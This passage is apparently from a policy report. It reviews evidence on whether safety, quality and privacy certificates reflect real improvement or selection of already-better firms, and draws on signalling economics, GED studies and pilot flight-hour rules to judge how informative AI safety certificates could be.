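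The selection effect seems to have been large. According to Bureau Veritas' *Harvard study shows health & safety management systems make for a safer workplace* (2022), which describes an earlier version of the research, each extra injury or illness was associated with a 21 per cent lower chance that a workplace would adopt the standard in the next two years. If that reduction compounds, a workplace with three more cases than another was about half as likely to adopt it.

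To measure improvement, Viswanathan and colleagues matched certified workplaces with uncertified ones that had seemed about as likely to seek a certificate, and compared how injuries changed in each group. Suppose both groups start with 4 injuries a year per 100 workers, and the certified group falls to 3 while the other falls to 3.75 because workplaces are getting safer in general. The estimated effect of certification is only the gap between 3.75 and 3, so the certified group's rate is 20 per cent lower than it would otherwise have been.

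This method can still give a certificate too much credit. A company might hire a safety director who buys better machine guards and also applies for certification. The guards would reduce injuries, but the drop would appear after certification and only in the certified group.

Whether certification makes companies safer or just attracts safer companies matters more to a government than to a customer. Suppose ordinary workplaces have 5 injuries per 100 workers, those about to seek a certificate have 4, and certification lowers this to 3.2. A customer choosing a certified supplier benefits from the whole gap of 1.8, whatever its cause. A government considering compulsory certification can hope for only the 0.8 that comes from improvement, and perhaps less, since reluctant companies may do the paperwork and little else.

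Bureau Veritas, which sells certification, says this research "eliminates all doubt" about the value of such standards. That claim is too strong for a result from roughly 300 certified workplaces, the sample size BSI gives.

A larger Danish study found no improvement after certification. *Effectiveness of OHSAS 18001 in reducing accidents at work* (Dyreborg, Vester Thorsen and colleagues, 2024) compared 805 workplaces that adopted a certified system with 12,297 matched workplaces that did not, between 2010 and 2018. The adopters' risk of severe accidents was already 14 per cent lower than the matched workplaces' two years before certification, and it was 15 per cent lower three years after. Their risk of reportable accidents of all kinds did not fall either.

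These figures are hard to reconcile with the American ones. If certification had cut severe accidents by a fifth, the adopters' risk would have dropped from 86 per cent of the other workplaces' risk to about 69 per cent. The Danish estimate three years after certification was 85 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 75 to 97. Both studies could be right, because the Danish one concentrated on severe accidents and the American one counted injuries and illnesses in general.

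Dyreborg and colleagues offer two explanations for the adopters' early lead. Either safer workplaces chose certification, or workplaces became safer while preparing for it. In the second case, seeking certification improved safety, but the improvement stopped before the auditors issued a certificate. The same could happen at an AI developer that spends a year improving its release procedures to pass its first audit and changes nothing afterwards.

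Either way, a Danish certificate gave customers a little information. If, for example, 2 per cent of uncertified workplaces have a severe accident in a given year, compared with 1.7 per cent of certified ones, the odds of avoiding such an accident that year are about 1.18 times as high for a certified workplace. That ratio is almost the same as the likelihood ratio of the imaginary lenient audit that passed 80 per cent of unsafe chatbots.

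In *OHSAS 18001 certification and operating performance*, Lo, Pagell and colleagues (2014) studied 211 manufacturers listed on American stock exchanges and found that safety, sales growth, productivity and profits improved with certification. The gains were larger at companies whose operations were more complex and more tightly coupled, meaning that a fault in one part spreads quickly to others. But Dyreborg (2022) describes the safety result as a fall in fines after inspections. Inspectors only fine breaches they notice, so a company with tidier records might receive fewer fines without having fewer injuries. Dyreborg also cites research that found no effect on accidents, and considers the literature inconclusive.

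### A quality standard and its side effects

ISO 9001, the quality-management standard, might reduce injuries by making work better organised, though that is not its purpose. Levine and Toffel tested this in *Quality Management and Job Quality* (2010), using a matched sample of nearly 1,000 Californian companies. Adopters were far less likely to go out of business, and those that survived grew faster in sales, employment and average earnings. Their injury rates declined slightly, but their total injury costs did not.

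Even the slight decline may be partly due to chance. An online appendix by Levine and Toffel compares the 471 adopters with their 471 matched companies before adoption. The adopters' typical injury costs were about 23 per cent higher. Where earlier records were available, the adopters' injury rates had risen by roughly 16 per cent over two years, while the other companies' had fallen by about 4 per cent. A company that has just had a couple of unusually bad years will probably have a better one next, whether or not it hires an auditor.

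The effect on survival looks too large to come from the certificate alone. In one of the appendix's models, adopters were about a twentieth as likely to close in any period as the companies they were matched with. The estimate is imprecise, but even the upper end of the 95 per cent interval puts their relative risk at about a quarter. Levine and Toffel checked whether the adopters had been in better financial health, and found that the two groups had almost identical credit ratings in the year of the match. But managers often know things that a credit agency does not. A manager who expects to shut the factory next year has no reason to pay for a certificate this year, so some of the gap is probably due to selection that the data did not capture.

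*From Quality Control to Labor Protection* studies the same standard, ISO 9001, in 92 countries from 1993 to 2012. It finds that a 1 per cent rise in the number of certificates went with a 0.04 per cent fall in the rate of workplace injuries. At that rate, a country that doubled its certificates would have an injury rate about 3 per cent lower. The link was stronger where the law gave workers less protection, which makes sense if private standards matter most where workers have little other protection. But we cannot tell from national totals whether the companies that got safer were the certified ones.

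### Holding a certificate without practising it

Some of this disagreement may arise because companies with the same certificate do very different things. Researchers have studied this among facilities certified to ISO 14001, the standard for environmental management. Overall, the certified facilities had no better environmental performance than uncertified ones. Only those that had put the standard properly into practice performed better.

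This is what Cihon and colleagues call symbol-substance decoupling, and it is a problem for anyone who can see only the certificate. If half of certified facilities pollute 20 per cent less than uncertified ones and the other half pollute the same amount, a customer who picks one at random can expect a 10 per cent reduction. To get the full 20 per cent, the customer would need information beyond the certificate to tell which half a supplier belonged to. *Making occupational health and safety management systems 'work'* (2020), a review of research on OHSAS 18001, similarly concludes that the standard succeeds only in certain combinations of circumstances inside a company.

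Transport provides some of the best evidence for managing safety through procedures. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *A systematic review of the effectiveness of safety management systems* concluded that these systems appear to reduce accidents in high-risk industries. However, it found few good evaluations and no agreement about which parts of a system make it effective. The most consistent candidates were managers' commitment and good communication about safety, both of which are difficult for an auditor to certify.

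Canada was the first country to make safety management systems compulsory in aviation, and its experience shows that a regulator can rely on them too heavily. Vertical's *When Safety Management Systems Fail* describes an operator whose staff routinely followed unsafe practices when working out an aircraft's weight, balance and performance. Managers condoned this, and the regulator didn't notice because it was concentrating on the operator's management processes. Canada's Transportation Safety Board warned that focusing on these processes "almost to the exclusion of verifying compliance with the regulations" could leave unsafe practices in place, and asked for more direct inspection.

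The link between procedure and accident is very clear here, since an overloaded or badly balanced aircraft may not fly properly. An inspector who redid a few calculations would probably have found the problem in an afternoon. *A Direct Path to Dependable Software* argues for direct evidence for software, and the Canadian case suggests that the argument holds even where everybody knows which procedure matters.

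### Accredited hospitals

Hospital accreditation is another large test. Accreditation here means certification, because an outside body assesses the hospital itself. *The impact of hospital accreditation on the quality of healthcare*, a systematic review, found 24 studies of patient outcomes. Fifteen reported a positive effect, five reported no effect, and no study found that accreditation did harm overall.

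That tally overstates the evidence for accreditation. It counts a small, weak study the same as a large, careful one, and journals may be less likely to publish studies that find no effect. The results on in-hospital deaths were mixed. The studies that found lower mortality covered only two schemes, one American and one Danish, and several of them compared hospitals that complied closely with the standards with hospitals that complied less. These comparisons can't show that compliance lowered mortality, because hospitals that were already better may also comply more closely.

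South Korean researchers tried to avoid this problem by following the same hospitals over time. *Association between Accreditation and In-Hospital Mortality in Patients with Major Cardiovascular Diseases* reports that fewer heart attack and stroke patients died within 30 days of admission after accreditation than before it. Staffing levels and the mix of patients had not changed significantly. But medicine improves with or without accreditation, which weakens a before-and-after comparison. If deaths from heart attacks were falling by 3 per cent a year everywhere, a hospital would record a fall of about 11 per cent over four years even if accreditation had no effect.

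The better evidence in the Korean paper is that hospitals that met the criteria for patient care, such as diagnosis, treatment and surgery, had lower death rates than hospitals that did not. These criteria are closely related to the care that keeps heart attack patients alive, so a causal link is plausible. But richer hospitals might both meet the criteria and save more patients for other reasons.

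Accreditation also seems to affect some outcomes more than others. *Comparison of Major Clinical Outcomes between Accredited and Nonaccredited Hospitals* reports that in earlier research, accreditation had a somewhat beneficial effect on short-term mortality but no clear effect on measures such as length of stay. In Denmark, patients at hospitals that complied closely with accreditation standards were less likely to die within 30 days but no less likely to need urgent readmission.

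The choice of accreditor appears to matter little. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes* compares American hospitals accredited by the Joint Commission with those accredited by its competitor DNV on 24 measures, including infections, complications and readmissions. Only deaths from heart failure differed significantly, in favour of the Joint Commission. Even if the two groups were identical and the measures independent, the chance of at least one significant difference among the 24 would be about 71 per cent. Every hospital in the comparison was accredited, so the result cannot show whether accreditation itself helps.

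### When the seal is a warning

Certified businesses can also do worse than uncertified ones. In the 2000s, many websites displayed a seal from TRUSTe, a company that certified their privacy practices. Edelman's *Certifications and Site Trustworthiness* checked more than 500,000 popular sites against SiteAdvisor, a service that rated how safe websites were. SiteAdvisor judged 5.4 per cent of the sites with TRUSTe's seal to be untrustworthy, compared with 2.5 per cent of the rest.

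The odds that a certified site was trustworthy were about 0.45 times the odds for an uncertified one. Almost 95 per cent of certified sites were still trustworthy, so a visitor who knew these figures should have trusted a site only slightly less on seeing the seal.

In *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, Edelman argues that the authorities issued seals without substantially verifying that sites deserved trust, which attracted the sites that most needed a seal to appear trustworthy. The difference between certified and uncertified sites remained when he looked only at more complex commercial sites, so it was not due only to simple, harmless sites having no use for a seal.

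TRUSTe (2006) rejected the conclusion. It called its process rigorous, and said that 12 per cent of applicants failed to earn a certificate and that every successful one had to change something first. Both claims are compatible with Edelman's figures. Suppose 100 sites apply and TRUSTe rejects 12, all of them untrustworthy, but about five of the 88 that pass are also untrustworthy. TRUSTe would have caught roughly 70 per cent of the untrustworthy applicants, but a site with its seal would still be more likely than usual to be untrustworthy, because about 17 of the 100 applicants were, in a market where the usual figure was 2.5 per cent. To judge whether a certificate is useful, customers therefore need to know who applied as well as how many were rejected.

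TRUSTe could more fairly have objected that Edelman judged its seal by SiteAdvisor's safety ratings, when its own rules concerned whether users could make an informed choice about their personal data. A site could honour its privacy policy and still be unsafe in other ways. But visitors saw a seal with the word "trust" in its name, and few would have guessed how little it covered. Edelman also disclosed that he sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, which is a reason to repeat the analysis with different ratings.

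### The record so far

| Certificate | Comparison | Result | Selection or improvement? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OHSAS 18001, United States | About 300 certified workplaces and matched uncertified ones | 20% fewer injury and illness cases after certification | Both |
| OHSAS 18001, Denmark | 805 adopters and 12,297 matched non-adopters | 14% lower risk of severe accidents before certification, 15% lower after | Selection, or improvement during preparation |
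| OHSAS 18001, listed US manufacturers | 211 certified companies | Better safety record, measured by fines | Improvement, but not measured in injuries |
| ISO 9001, California | Nearly 1,000 matched companies | Slightly lower injury rates; no fall in injury costs | Unclear, since adopters' injuries had been rising |
| ISO 14001 | Certified and uncertified facilities | No overall difference; better results where practice was thorough | Depends on what the facility does |
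| Safety management systems in high-risk industries | Review of a few good evaluations | Fewer accidents | Probably some improvement |
| Hospital accreditation | 24 studies of patients' outcomes | 15 positive, 5 with no positive effect; mixed on deaths | Hard to separate |
| TRUSTe seal | More than 500,000 websites | 5.4% of certified sites untrustworthy, 2.5% of others | Adverse selection |

The favourable results are mostly modest, and the evidence that certificates attract particular kinds of applicants is more consistent than the evidence that they improve them. Whether a certificate attracts better or worse applicants probably depends on how hard it is to get. A factory seeking OHSAS 18001 has to build a management system and let auditors inspect it, which is easier if the factory is already well run. According to Edelman, a website could get its seal with little checking. An AI certificate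 that auditors award after reading documents could resemble the website's seal more closely, especially now that a chatbot can write the documents.

### Which conditions carry over to AI

Researchers could measure these effects because injuries and deaths are common and recorded. A study comparing two equally large groups needs about 640 cases of a harm to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 20 per cent reduction in it. If a chatbot gave a seriously wrong drug dose once in 10,000 consultations, about seven million consultations would produce that many cases, and a popular product could reach that number. No study could wait for 640 catastrophes. Studies could therefore test whether AI certificates predict fewer everyday errors, but the results would not establish whether certified developers are any better at preventing disasters, because the procedures that prevent the two may be quite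 different.

The small number of developers is a further obstacle. The Danish study covered more than 13,000 workplaces, and its estimate still had a wide range of uncertainty. Only a handful of companies build the most advanced models. If five of them were certified and five were not, one bad year at a single company could reverse the result. Research on certificates is more promising for the much larger number of firms that build ordinary products on those models.

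Technology also changes faster in AI than in most factories. The American injury study drew on two decades of certificates, and a press or a forklift works in much the same way after twenty years. An AI developer would probably replace its model many times during even a three-year follow-up. Viswanathan and colleagues describe their findings as only promising evidence for ISO 45001, which is based directly on the standard they studied. ISO/IEC 42001 covers a different subject, so their findings are much weaker evidence for it. The findings should transfer best to the parts of a developer's work that change slowly, such as controlling who can copy the model's weights, responding quickly to alarms, and investigating complaints.

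In factories and aviation, people also know fairly well which procedures prevent which accidents. A guard keeps hands out of a saw, and a correct loading calculation keeps an aircraft in balance. Some AI procedures have similarly clear effects. Fixing a known security flaw stops attackers from using it, and cutting a test network off from the internet stops agents from reaching other companies' servers. Nobody yet knows how much difference other procedures make, such as having a committee review a model for signs of deception. A hospital should give more weight to a certificate if the hospital can explain how the certified procedure would have prevented the harm it fears, and if the auditor checked the procedure itself and not only the system around it.

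Much of the missing evidence could be collected fairly cheaply. Certifiers would have to let researchers see who applied, who failed and when each certificate began, as the OHSAS certifiers did with some of their records. Regulators would have to collect incident data from certified and uncertified companies in the same way, including data from before certification, so that researchers could tell whether certified companies had become safer or were already safer. The best time to start would be while certification is still voluntary for most AI companies, because once a law requires it of everyone, researchers will have no uncertified companies for comparison.

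## Comparison with credentials that signal productivity

In the American study of OHSAS certificates, certified workplaces were safer partly because certification improved safety and partly because safer workplaces were more likely to seek certification. Economists have had a similar debate for half a century about why graduates earn more than other workers. On the *human-capital* view, school taught them useful skills. On the *signalling* view, capable people find it easier to graduate, so employers would pay more for a degree even if the courses taught nothing.

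### Spence's model

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) gave the signalling view its standard form. In its example, some workers produce 1 and others produce 2, and an employer cannot tell them apart before hiring. Workers can choose any amount of schooling, y, which costs the less productive workers y and the more productive ones y/2, counting time and effort as well as money. The employer pays 2 to anyone with at least y* of schooling and 1 to everyone else.

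Nobody gains from stopping short of y* or going beyond it, so each worker chooses between no schooling and exactly y*:

- A less productive worker ends up with 1 if he stays away and 2 − y* if he attends. He stays away if y* is more than 1.
- A more productive worker ends up with 1 if she stays away and 2 − y*/2 if she attends. She attends if y* is less than 2.

The two groups separate whenever y* is between 1 and 2. If y* is 1.5, for example, attending would leave the less productive worker with 0.5, so he doesn't attend. The more productive worker does, and is left with 1.25. The employer can identify every worker correctly, although nobody has learned anything in class.

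This sorting can be wasteful. A schooling requirement of 1.1 would separate the groups just as well as one of 1.9, and would cost each graduate 0.55 instead of 0.95. If the groups were the same size and schooling did not exist, the employer would pay everyone the average, 1.5, and both groups would be better off than under any requirement that separates them. Similarly, a safety certificate that requires more paperwork than is needed to deter careless developers sorts developers no better and costs the careful ones more.

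If schooling costs productive and unproductive workers the same, employers cannot use it to tell them apart. Spence shows that employers might still demand it. Suppose they believe that anyone without the credential must be unproductive, and pay the average wage to anyone who has it. As long as the credential costs less than the difference in pay, everyone gets it. Employers then never meet a productive worker without it, so nothing corrects their belief. A management certificate could survive in the same way if every large supplier holds it because every large customer asks for it.

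A credential may also indicate one kind of ability but not another. Spence notes that the cost of a signal can fall with one productive ability but be unrelated to another. For instance, a developer that keeps meticulous records of personal data might find a management audit easy to pass and still be careless about whether its chatbot can write code to attack hospital servers.

### A safety certificate on the same model

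In Spence's example with y* at 1.5, the credential raises a worker's pay by 1 and costs the two groups 0.75 and 1.5. A certificate that separates safe developers from unsafe ones has to meet the same condition:

*cost to a safe developer < benefit of the certificate < cost to an unsafe developer*

In Spence's model, all workers gain the same amount from the credential, but a large AI developer gains more from a certificate than a small one because it has more sales to protect. This difference can stop certificates from separating safe developers from unsafe ones. Suppose a certificate is worth £5 million to a large developer and £500,000 to a small one, and that a developer of either size may be safe, with 4 serious faults in its product, or unsafe, with 60. One scheme charges a flat audit fee of £1 million and requires no repairs. Another has no fee but requires developers to repair every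 fault, at £100,000 each.

| Developer | Worth of the certificate | Pays the £1 million fee? | Cost of repairs | Makes the repairs? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, safe | £5 million | Yes | £400,000 | Yes |
| Large, unsafe | £5 million | Yes | £6 million | No |
| Small, safe | £500,000 | No | £400,000 | Yes |
| Small, unsafe | £500,000 | No | £6 million | No |

Under the flat fee, rich developers get certified and poor ones don't, so a hospital would learn only that a certified developer was large. If repairs were compulsory instead, certification would distinguish safe developers from unsafe ones. A real scheme would have to charge for the audit, but in this example a fee of more than £100,000 on top of the repairs would drive away the small, safe developer.

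Compulsory repair also makes products safer, even if developers do it only to get the certificate. If the certificate became worth £8 million to large developers, the unsafe one would profit from repairing all 60 faults. The hospital could no longer tell which developers had been careful from the start, but every certified product would be free of those faults. Repairs are like schooling that makes workers more productive, whereas an unproductive worker who got the degree in Spence's model would still be unproductive, because it teaches nothing.

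All of this depends on the auditors finding the faults. If they found only half, the large, unsafe developer could get a certificate worth £5 million by spending £3 million on 30 repairs, and would sell a certified product that still had 30 serious faults.

### What a diploma is worth by itself

To test whether a credential works as a signal, researchers have to compare equally skilled people with and without it. One such comparison uses the GED, a credential that American school dropouts can earn through five tests as a substitute for finishing high school. In 1990, each state could set its own pass mark above a national minimum, so the same scores could earn the credential in Texas but not in New York.

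Tyler, Murnane and Willett (2000), in *Estimating the Labor Market Signaling Value of the GED*, matched the GED scores of dropouts aged 16 to 21 with their earnings five years later. White dropouts with borderline scores earned $9,628 on average in a group of states where those scores were enough to pass, and $7,849 in New York and Florida, where they were not. Some of that $1,779 gap could have come from differences between the states' economies. Among dropouts who scored well enough to pass anywhere, the gap was only $305. Tyler, Murnane and Willett subtracted this second gap from the first and estimated that the credential was worth about $1,470 a year, or 19 per cent. A more conservative comparison gave 10 per cent. They found no statistically significant effect for minority dropouts, which they call a puzzle.

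The borderline dropouts who passed had no better scores than those who failed, so employers were probably paying them as if they were typical GED holders. A hospital could likewise mistake a borderline AI system for a typical certified one if it sees only a pass/fail certificate and not the underlying results.

In the comparison that showed a 19 per cent gain, GED holders earned less than the others for the first two years, and their advantage appeared only later. This doesn't fit a simple signalling explanation, in which a credential should be worth most at the start, when employers know least about a worker. Tyler and colleagues suggest that the credential may help people into jobs that offer training, which would take time to raise their earnings.

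Other studies found less evidence that the GED raises earnings. Texas raised its pass mark in 1997, and Lofstrom and Tyler (2008), in *Modeling the signaling value of the GED*, compared dropouts who had passed before the change with those who got the same scores afterwards and failed. They found no evidence that the credential raised earnings, and suspect this was because the Texas pass mark had been low for so long. If so, employers had noticed that the credential was easy to get and had stopped paying more to workers who held it.

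Research on ordinary diplomas gives a similar result. In some states, pupils must pass a final exam to get a high school diploma. *The Signaling Value of a High School Diploma* (Clark and Martorell, 2014) compares the earnings of workers who barely passed with those of workers who barely failed. The paper argues that a diploma cannot itself make anyone more productive, so any difference in earnings must come from signalling. It found little evidence of a difference. An earlier version with the same title (Martorell and Clark, 2010) used records from Florida and Texas and could rule out an effect larger than 5 or 6 per cent.

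That is strong evidence about the diploma, but weaker evidence about schooling. A pupil who narrowly fails the final exam has still spent years in school and can say so on a job application. Employers may treat those years as the signal and largely ignore the diploma.

### Learning from the work

Employers also don't have to rely on a credential for long, because they can watch the work. *Employer Learning and Statistical Discrimination* (Altonji and Pierret, 2001) followed young American men who had taken an aptitude test for a research survey. Over the years, schooling had less influence on their pay, and ability that was hard to see at first had more. This is consistent with employers judging new workers by their schooling and then learning what they can do.

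*Approaches to Learn about Employer Learning* (Ablay and Lange, 2022) shows how much the pay associated with schooling and test scores can change over a career. For Americans born between 1957 and 1964, an extra year of schooling went with roughly 11 per cent more pay at the start of a career, falling towards about 5 per cent later. A good test score went with almost no extra pay at first, rising towards about 16 per cent. Employers' initial errors about workers halved within about three years, as *The Speed of Employer Learning* (Lange, 2007) had also found. Employers seem to have learned more slowly since then. For Americans born in the early 1980s, Ablay and Lange estimate that errors take about eight years to halve.

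The faster employers learn how productive a worker is, the less of the return to education can come from signalling. If they learn quickly, a misleading degree brings only a few years of undeserved pay, which would hardly justify the years spent earning it. Ablay and Lange therefore conclude that signalling accounts for at most about a quarter of the return to education, though they warn that the evidence is thin. This limit may also be too low for younger workers, since in Lange's calculations signalling could account for up to 47 per cent when employers learn slowly, and the newer estimates suggest that they now learn even more slowly.

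Norway provides a more direct measurement. It raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine, with districts making the change at different times. Employers in large towns probably knew the local rule and would not have taken two extra compulsory years as a sign of ability, so any increase in pay there should reflect what pupils had learned. Employers were less likely to know the rules in small places nearby, where the same two years could also work as a signal. Ablay and Lange describe research that compared the two and attributed 70 per cent of the increase in pay to learning and 30 per cent to signalling.

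A hospital should reason like the employers in the large towns, and credit a compulsory audit only with whatever improvement it brings.

For common errors, the hospital could watch the chatbot at work, as an employer watches a new recruit. Suppose a good chatbot gives a wrong answer once in 1,000 consultations and a bad one once in 100. A run of 500 correct answers is about 90 times as likely from the good one, so a busy hospital could find out within days whether a certificate had misled it about everyday accuracy.

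Catastrophes are different because customers can learn little about their risk from experience. Suppose one developer's products have a 1-in-100,000 chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and another's have a 1-in-1,000 chance. Ten years without a catastrophe is only about 1.01 times as likely for the safer developer, although the other is a hundred times as dangerous. Customers might therefore believe for decades that a certificate protects them from disaster, and their experience would be almost the same whether they were right or wrong.

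Reputation can partly substitute for a costly signal. Job seekers in Spence's model enter the market too seldom to build a reputation for honesty, so the cost of the signal makes it credible instead. An AI developer sells to the same customers year after year, so it has more to lose from a false claim. But its reputation suffers only from failures that people notice, which gives it little reason to guard against a danger that may not appear for decades.

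### Credentials that count time

Some credentials for workers record hours, as the chatbot's certificate does. American colleges measure study in credits, which are based largely on teaching time, and a normal academic year is 30 credits. Students also have to pass their courses, but the credit itself measures how much they studied, not how much they know. The GED tests what candidates know, regardless of how long they spent in a classroom. The tests take seven and three-quarter hours. One survey put the median preparation time at about 20 hours, though Tyler and colleagues think that may be an underestimate.

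Among people with the same test scores, those who spend longer in school seem to earn a lot more. Tyler and colleagues analysed a survey of Americans who were in the tenth grade, at about 16, in 1980. A decade later, among white respondents who had the same test scores at that age, high school graduates were earning about 46 per cent more than dropouts with no credential. GED holders were earning only about 10 per cent more, a difference that could have been due to chance. Graduates may have learned a good deal after the tenth grade, or they may have been more persistent all along. Either way, their years in school reflected something employers cared about that the test scores had missed.

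The flight-hour requirement for American airline pilots is a closer parallel. A pilot generally needs at least 1,500 hours of flying before an airline can hire them. According to FLYING's *Flight Safety Foundation Calls for Sweeping Changes to Pilot Training*, Congress adopted the requirement after families of people killed in a crash lobbied for it, and only a handful of other countries have a similar one.

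The 1,500 hours must include at least 500 of cross-country flying, 250 in command, 100 at night and 75 on instruments, according to ALPA (2026), the airline pilots' union. These requirements add up to 925 hours at most, so pilots can fill much of the rest with whatever flying is easiest to get. AirlineGeeks' *The 1,500-Hour Rule Explained* (2025) reports that many teach beginners or tow advertising banners.

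Do pilots with more hours perform better? AOPA's *So you want to be an airline pilot?* gives figures from a study by professors at American aviation colleges, which recorded how many new pilots failed to complete their airline's training:

| Flight hours when hired | Did not complete training |
|---|---|
| Fewer than 500 | 4.4% |
| 501 to 1,000 | 3.4% |
| More than 1,500 | 7.9% |

The most experienced pilots did worst in training. A degree in aviation was a better sign than long experience, since 4.2 per cent of pilots with one dropped out or failed, compared with 7.1 per cent of those without. A pilot with thousands of hours who is still applying for a junior job may have been turned down by other airlines, so these figures do not prove that flying makes pilots worse. They also measure only whether pilots completed a training course, not how safely they flew over the next thirty years.

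Other evidence is no clearer. According to a report described by the Flight Safety Foundation, a non-profit group, some earlier studies found that experience had a significant effect on performance, while others found almost none. Many of these studies included private pilots, some with fewer than 100 flight hours, so their results may not apply to airlines. The Air Current, a trade publication, says there is little evidence linking flight hours to accidents and doubts there ever will be, because pilots and their experience vary so much.

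Supporters of the 1,500-hour rule point out that American airlines became safer after it took effect. FLYING replies that nobody has tied the improvement to the rule with solid data. ALPA's own account also lists better training in recovering from a loss of control, tighter limits on working hours and the use of safety management systems, so nobody can say how much the rule contributed.

European regulators offer another way to become an airline pilot, the multi-crew pilot licence, which relies on assessments of proficiency. Its opponents worry that pilots with few hours may be less competent, according to the ATSB. In America, Republic, a regional airline, asked in 2022 for permission to hire graduates of its own academy at 750 hours, as airlines can with military pilots. The Federal Aviation Administration refused because it had not seen enough evidence that the academy's training was equivalent.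 It was reasonable to ask for evidence, but the 1,500-hour rule would be hard to justify by the same standard. Once a number of hours is in law, people who want to replace it have to prove their case, and nobody has to keep defending the number. AI regulators should consider this before they write a minimum number of testing hours into a rule.

Comparing the chatbot's 3,000 hours of testing to a pilot's flight hours overstates the value of the testing in one respect. A pilot can learn from every flight, so flight hours might build skill as well as demonstrate it. The chatbot doesn't learn during testing, and becomes safer only if the developer acts on what the testers find. Airlines also put new pilots through training that some fail, so they never have to rely on the logbook alone, whereas a hospital that sees only the hours on a certificate has no such check.

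### What happens when a costly signal becomes cheap

Spence's condition can hold for years and then fail because of a new technology. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) studies this on Freelancer.com, where employers post small coding jobs and workers reply with a price and a short written proposal. Before chatbots were common, tailoring a proposal to a job took effort, and more capable workers put in more of it. The paper uses a language model to score how closely each proposal fitted the job, and click records to estimate how long the worker spent on the proposal.

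In that period, employers valued tailored proposals highly. Making a proposal one standard deviation more tailored improved a worker's chances of being hired as much as cutting the bid by $26, in a sample where bids ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because it reflected effort, which predicted whether the worker would complete the job.

In April 2023, the site introduced its own tool for writing proposals with AI. Among proposals written with the tool, the better-tailored ones tended to come from workers who had made less effort. As language models spread, employers became much less willing to pay for tailoring, and tailoring no longer predicted whether the workers they hired would finish the job.

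To estimate the damage, Galdin and Silbert modelled the market as it was before chatbots, then removed the written signal. In the simulation, employers hired the most capable fifth of workers 19 per cent less often and the least capable fifth 14 per cent more often. Other information did little to replace the signal, because the characteristics employers could see, including workers' reputations on the site, explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in ability. These simulated results cover one kind of work and exclude any other effects chatbots may have had on the market, such as making workers more productive.

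When employers in the simulated market couldn't recognise ability, workers had to compete on price. Capable workers tended to have higher costs, so they lost jobs to cheaper, less capable ones. AI certificates could fail in a similar way. Careful AI developers also have higher costs, because they pay for testing and repairs. If careless developers can use a chatbot to generate equally impressive risk assessments, customers will have less reason to pay more for care, and careful developers will be under pressure to take less of it.

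Employers in the simulation lost little because wages fell by 5 per cent, which roughly made up for the weaker workers. The total loss to employers and workers together was about 1 per cent. This mild result is a poor guide to AI, because a dangerous model can harm people who had no part in buying it, while a bad freelancer mostly harms the person who chose the lowest bid.

Certificates that depend on more than documents should still be informative when chatbots make documents easy to write. For example, if an auditor repeats the original attack and it still works, the developer won't get credit for a repair, whatever a chatbot has written about it.

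The credentials in this comparison differ most in how soon a relying party can discover a mistake and in who suffers from it:

| | Degree or diploma | Pilot's flight hours | Freelancer's written proposal | AI process certificate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden quality | How productive the worker will be | How well the pilot will fly, especially in an emergency | Whether the worker can do the job | How safe the system is, including against rare harms |
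| Who bears the cost | The student, in time, effort and fees | The pilot, though some of the flying is paid work | The worker, but chatbots have made the cost tiny | The developer, which may pass it on to customers |
| Feedback | Employers watch the work, and their errors halve in about three to eight years | Training exposes some weak pilots early, but accidents are rare | The employer soon sees whether the job is finished | Common errors show up quickly; a catastrophe may be the first sign of a dangerous fault |
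| Ease of faking | Hard, because it takes years of attendance and exams | Hours are slow to build up, but pilots can choose easy ones | Very easy with a chatbot | Easy for documents; harder for repairs that an auditor retests |
| Harm from a wrong inference | An employer overpays or hires the wrong person | Passengers and crew may die | A small job goes badly | Customers and strangers suffer, possibly in large numbers |
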